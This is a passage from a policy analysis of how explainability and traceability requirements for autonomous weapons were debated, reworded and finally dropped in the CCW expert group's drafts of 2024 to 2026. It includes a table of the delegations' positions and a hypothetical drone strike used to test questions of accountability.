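Christie and colleagues want traceability partly to support accountability, but correlating outputs with inputs doesn't identify anyone to hold accountable. Masking might connect the flour lorry's score to the dirt track, but investigators would still have to find out who approved version 8, who lowered the threshold, and what each of them knew. Boulanin and Bo use "traceability" for this link back to people, which is the more useful sense for assigning responsibility.

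Correlation is still valuable because it can clear people of blame. If version 8 had given the lorry a score of 0.97, the drone would have attacked at either threshold, and lowering the threshold would have made no difference to the driver. Without the replay, the officer might have been blamed for a death she didn't cause.

Boulanin and Bo also suggest that a ban on weapons whose failures nobody can trace could cover unexplainable machine learning. They are right that opacity can hide the cause of a strike. But they make a stronger case for keeping records than for banning opaque software, because an officer who ignored a signed warning is to blame whether or not anyone can explain the classifier.

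Explanations matter more when everybody followed the rules and the dispute is about whether they should have foreseen the fault. If replays and further tests can't settle it, a criminal court should acquit, because the prosecution has to prove guilt. The driver's family should still be compensated. States could agree to compensate civilians in such cases without proof that anyone was to blame, so that an army that chose software it couldn't explain would have to pay them.

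## What states have agreed about explainability and traceability

In 2019 the members of the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, responsibility can't pass to machines, the weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command, and states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. None mentions explainability or traceability. The principles aren't a treaty, but delegates still reuse their wording when they can't agree on anything newer.

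### In and out of the drafts

In 2024 the chair of the GGE, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes it as a series of "boxes", each covering one part of a possible instrument. At least one early version must have included the disputed terms, because France and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed their return in 2026.

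The version of December 2025 used neither word. The GGE on LAWS asked instead for measures that serve some of the same purposes:

- those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects
- testing, realistic simulations and training give people an understanding of its capabilities and limitations
- the weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, for instance by learning in flight
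- operators have "understandable human-machine interfaces"
- states try to prevent and mitigate automation bias.

An army that followed this list would probably find out that its drone was unreliable on dirt tracks, and would tell the officer who launched it. But nobody would have to explain why the drone had flagged a particular lorry. The draft also required states to investigate incidents, but did not specify what records they should keep for those investigations.

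The list set out measures that states "should" take, some of them "in addition to their legal obligations". In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the group to delete that phrase because the campaigners wanted the text to become a binding instrument.

By July the disputed terms were back in the draft, where paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph. The ICRC read it together with the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. In its view, the two provisions put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

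This provision moved from paragraph 39 to 40(c) in the chair's suggestions for the September session, then back to paragraph 39 when he deleted an earlier paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he was referring to this provision on 3 September when he acknowledged that some delegations saw terminology in paragraph 39 as "not being agreed terms under IHL".

Delegates had debated the provision the day before. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate in automatic, unofficial transcripts, which may not be word for word. The French and Israeli delegates each read out part of the provision. In these two parts, states were asked to ensure that autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably, and that their functioning and effects are "predictable, explainable and traceable".

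The chair removed the word "adequate" from the provision because some delegations found it ambiguous. Others then objected that this made the requirement absolute.

### Who objected, and why

| Delegation | What it would accept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| China | "Reliable" only | International rules should leave room for national regulation |
| United States | Testing for reliability | IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon |
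| India | "Predictable" and "reliable" | The other two terms have no common interpretation, and their consequences for design are unknown |
| Israel | "Sufficiently" predictable and reliable | The other two set no precise standard, and IHL doesn't require certainty about effects |
| Russia | Talks on definitions first | States don't yet know what the terms mean or how to apply them |
| United Kingdom | All except "traceable" | "Traceable" largely repeats "explainable" |
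| France | All four, with "adequately" added | Total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary |
| Pakistan, Brazil, ICRC | All four | Lawful use and accountability depend on them |

France's position resembles NATO's, which, according to Christie and colleagues, requires some but not complete explainability. Australia, Singapore, Japan and Türkiye also wanted a qualifier. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability isn't a realistic standard for systems that learn. Christie and colleagues would go further than any of them and accept some weapons with no explainability.

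The American objection can be consistent with Directive 3000.09, which requires technologies that relevant personnel can explain. A government can set a standard for its own forces, and keep the power to change it, without wanting to answer to other states for meeting it.

#### Whether the terms mean anything definite

The debate supported the complaint that delegates had no shared meaning for these words. Pakistan argued that nobody could establish individual accountability after a strike without traceability and explainability. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, Britain replied that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing an AI system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than to finding an accountable decision-maker. India, which didn't want the word "traceable", proposed "proper tracing and record keeping" of weapons to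 stop terrorists from getting them.

Records of which officer decided what would help with the accountability Pakistan wanted, but they aren't traceability as Britain understood it. This confusion is a good reason to define the terms, which Russia offered to help do, but a weaker reason to delete them. Norway pointed out that the group was only drafting elements for later work, and that nobody can settle every interpretation of a concept. IHL also relies on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", for which states have never agreed a measure. But those words have an advantage over "explainable" because they belong to established duties that lawyers and courts have been interpreting for decades.

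#### Whether existing law is enough

The United States said that several paragraphs misstated IHL or went beyond the group's mandate. On predictable effects, Israel said that an attacker must make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information available, but that unexpected things often happen in battle and don't by themselves make an attack unlawful.

Pakistan gave the fullest reply. Under the draft, people would have to determine from a weapon's anticipated effects that using it would comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that they can do that only if they can anticipate how the weapon will behave and it behaves that way consistently. This part of the argument is convincing even on Israel's account of the law, since an officer can't reasonably estimate the harm from a drone whose behaviour nobody can foresee. As Norway said, the text doesn't require certainty if it is read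 in good faith.

The second part, about accountability, is overstated, since records of an officer's decisions can be enough to hold her responsible without any explanation of the classifier. When Türkiye argued that it was still unsettled who bears criminal responsibility for an autonomous attack, the chair replied that he had introduced terms such as traceability because of this difficulty.

Ireland and the ICRC also rejected the assumption that the group should only restate existing law. Ireland called IHL "a floor, not a ceiling". Both cited the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which adds technical requirements to the general rules and so sets a precedent for regulating how weapons are built. For example, an anti-personnel mine must give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron. Anyone with a detector can check whether a mine meets this requirement, but the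 drafts on autonomous weapons offered no comparable check because the delegates had no agreed test for whether a classifier is explainable.

Utrecht University, speaking as an observer, suggested that the group write the substance of the four concepts into other paragraphs instead of continuing to argue over the labels. In its view, predictability was already covered by the ban on weapons with effects that users can't anticipate, and explainability by the requirement that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. Traceability was the least well covered, so Utrecht proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, detailed enough to review how a weapon had functioned.

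This was probably the day's most useful proposal for investigators, because good logs would let them replay the strike on the flour lorry whether or not a treaty used the word "traceable". However, the chair said the next morning that he had reduced the paragraph on investigations to its essence, to avoid interfering in states' internal matters.

### The last two days

In his revised draft of 3 September, the chair kept the disputed concepts and tried to clarify what they required, but explainability seems to have lost ground. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Chile complained that it was no longer on a par with reliability, predictability and traceability, and Peru welcomed only those three. That was roughly the opposite of what Britain had asked for. Many delegations were ready to accept the draft as a compromise, but Norway called it a "razor-thin landing zone"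 and warned against weakening it further.

The text changed again before the group adopted it. According to the United Nations transcript, on the Friday evening the chair suspended the formal session, proposed to "stop the clock", and sent delegates to another room to finish. This probably explains why the chair dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

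According to Human Rights Watch, the final version contains none of the four terms. Reliability was also removed, although none of Wednesday's critics had specifically asked for that. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text as a whole, but doesn't identify who got the four terms removed. Wednesday's debate shows that China, India and Israel also had reasons to want at least two of them removed. Because the group works by consensus, one determined objector could have kept the terms out of the final version.

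Part of the provision survived. When the chair presented the report the following week, he told the United Nations committee preparing the Review Conference that it requires that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". Under the December draft, states were to ensure that people actually understood them. The chair had changed the wording on 3 September because, he said, it is difficult to ensure understanding.

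The difference could matter if, for example, the drone's file contains a clear warning about dirt tracks but the officer who launches it has never opened the file. Her army arguably meets the adopted wording, because the drone's effects can be understood, but it would have fallen short of the December wording. A drone whose effects nobody could work out would satisfy neither wording.

The remaining requirement covers effects, so the cut matters less to reviewers and commanders than it first appears. It matters more to investigators than to either group, because the requirement does not help them reconstruct why a drone destroyed a particular lorry.

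### The Review Conference and what binds states now

The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse their elements without prejudice to future discussions. Several governments had already qualified their agreement. Türkiye stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and didn't require anyone to share source code or training data. Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria thought another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing.

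Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Before the conference, a committee of the UN General Assembly also voted 163 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, and the CCW works by consensus, so a majority can't overrule a minority.

The Review Conference, which met from 16 to 21 November 2026, gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding. Delegates can propose explainability and traceability again in that time, but they will have to persuade the same objectors to restore the words. Ireland had hoped to keep them in the text so that later negotiators could develop them.

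Until states agree on more, the binding rules are those of IHL and any rules governments impose on their own forces. The officer with the lorry drone must still comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. If she can't do this because nobody knows how the drone behaves on that road, using it may be unlawful, even though no treaty contains the word "explainable". But IHL doesn't specify how well she has to understand the drone or expressly require anyone to explain its outputs.

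National rules sometimes require more. American forces must follow Directive 3000.09 while it remains in force, and NATO and Britain have their own principles, but none of these binds an army outside the government or alliance that adopted it. Two armies could therefore fly identical drones over the same road and owe civilian drivers on it the same care under customary law, even if only one army had to employ someone who could explain the technology.
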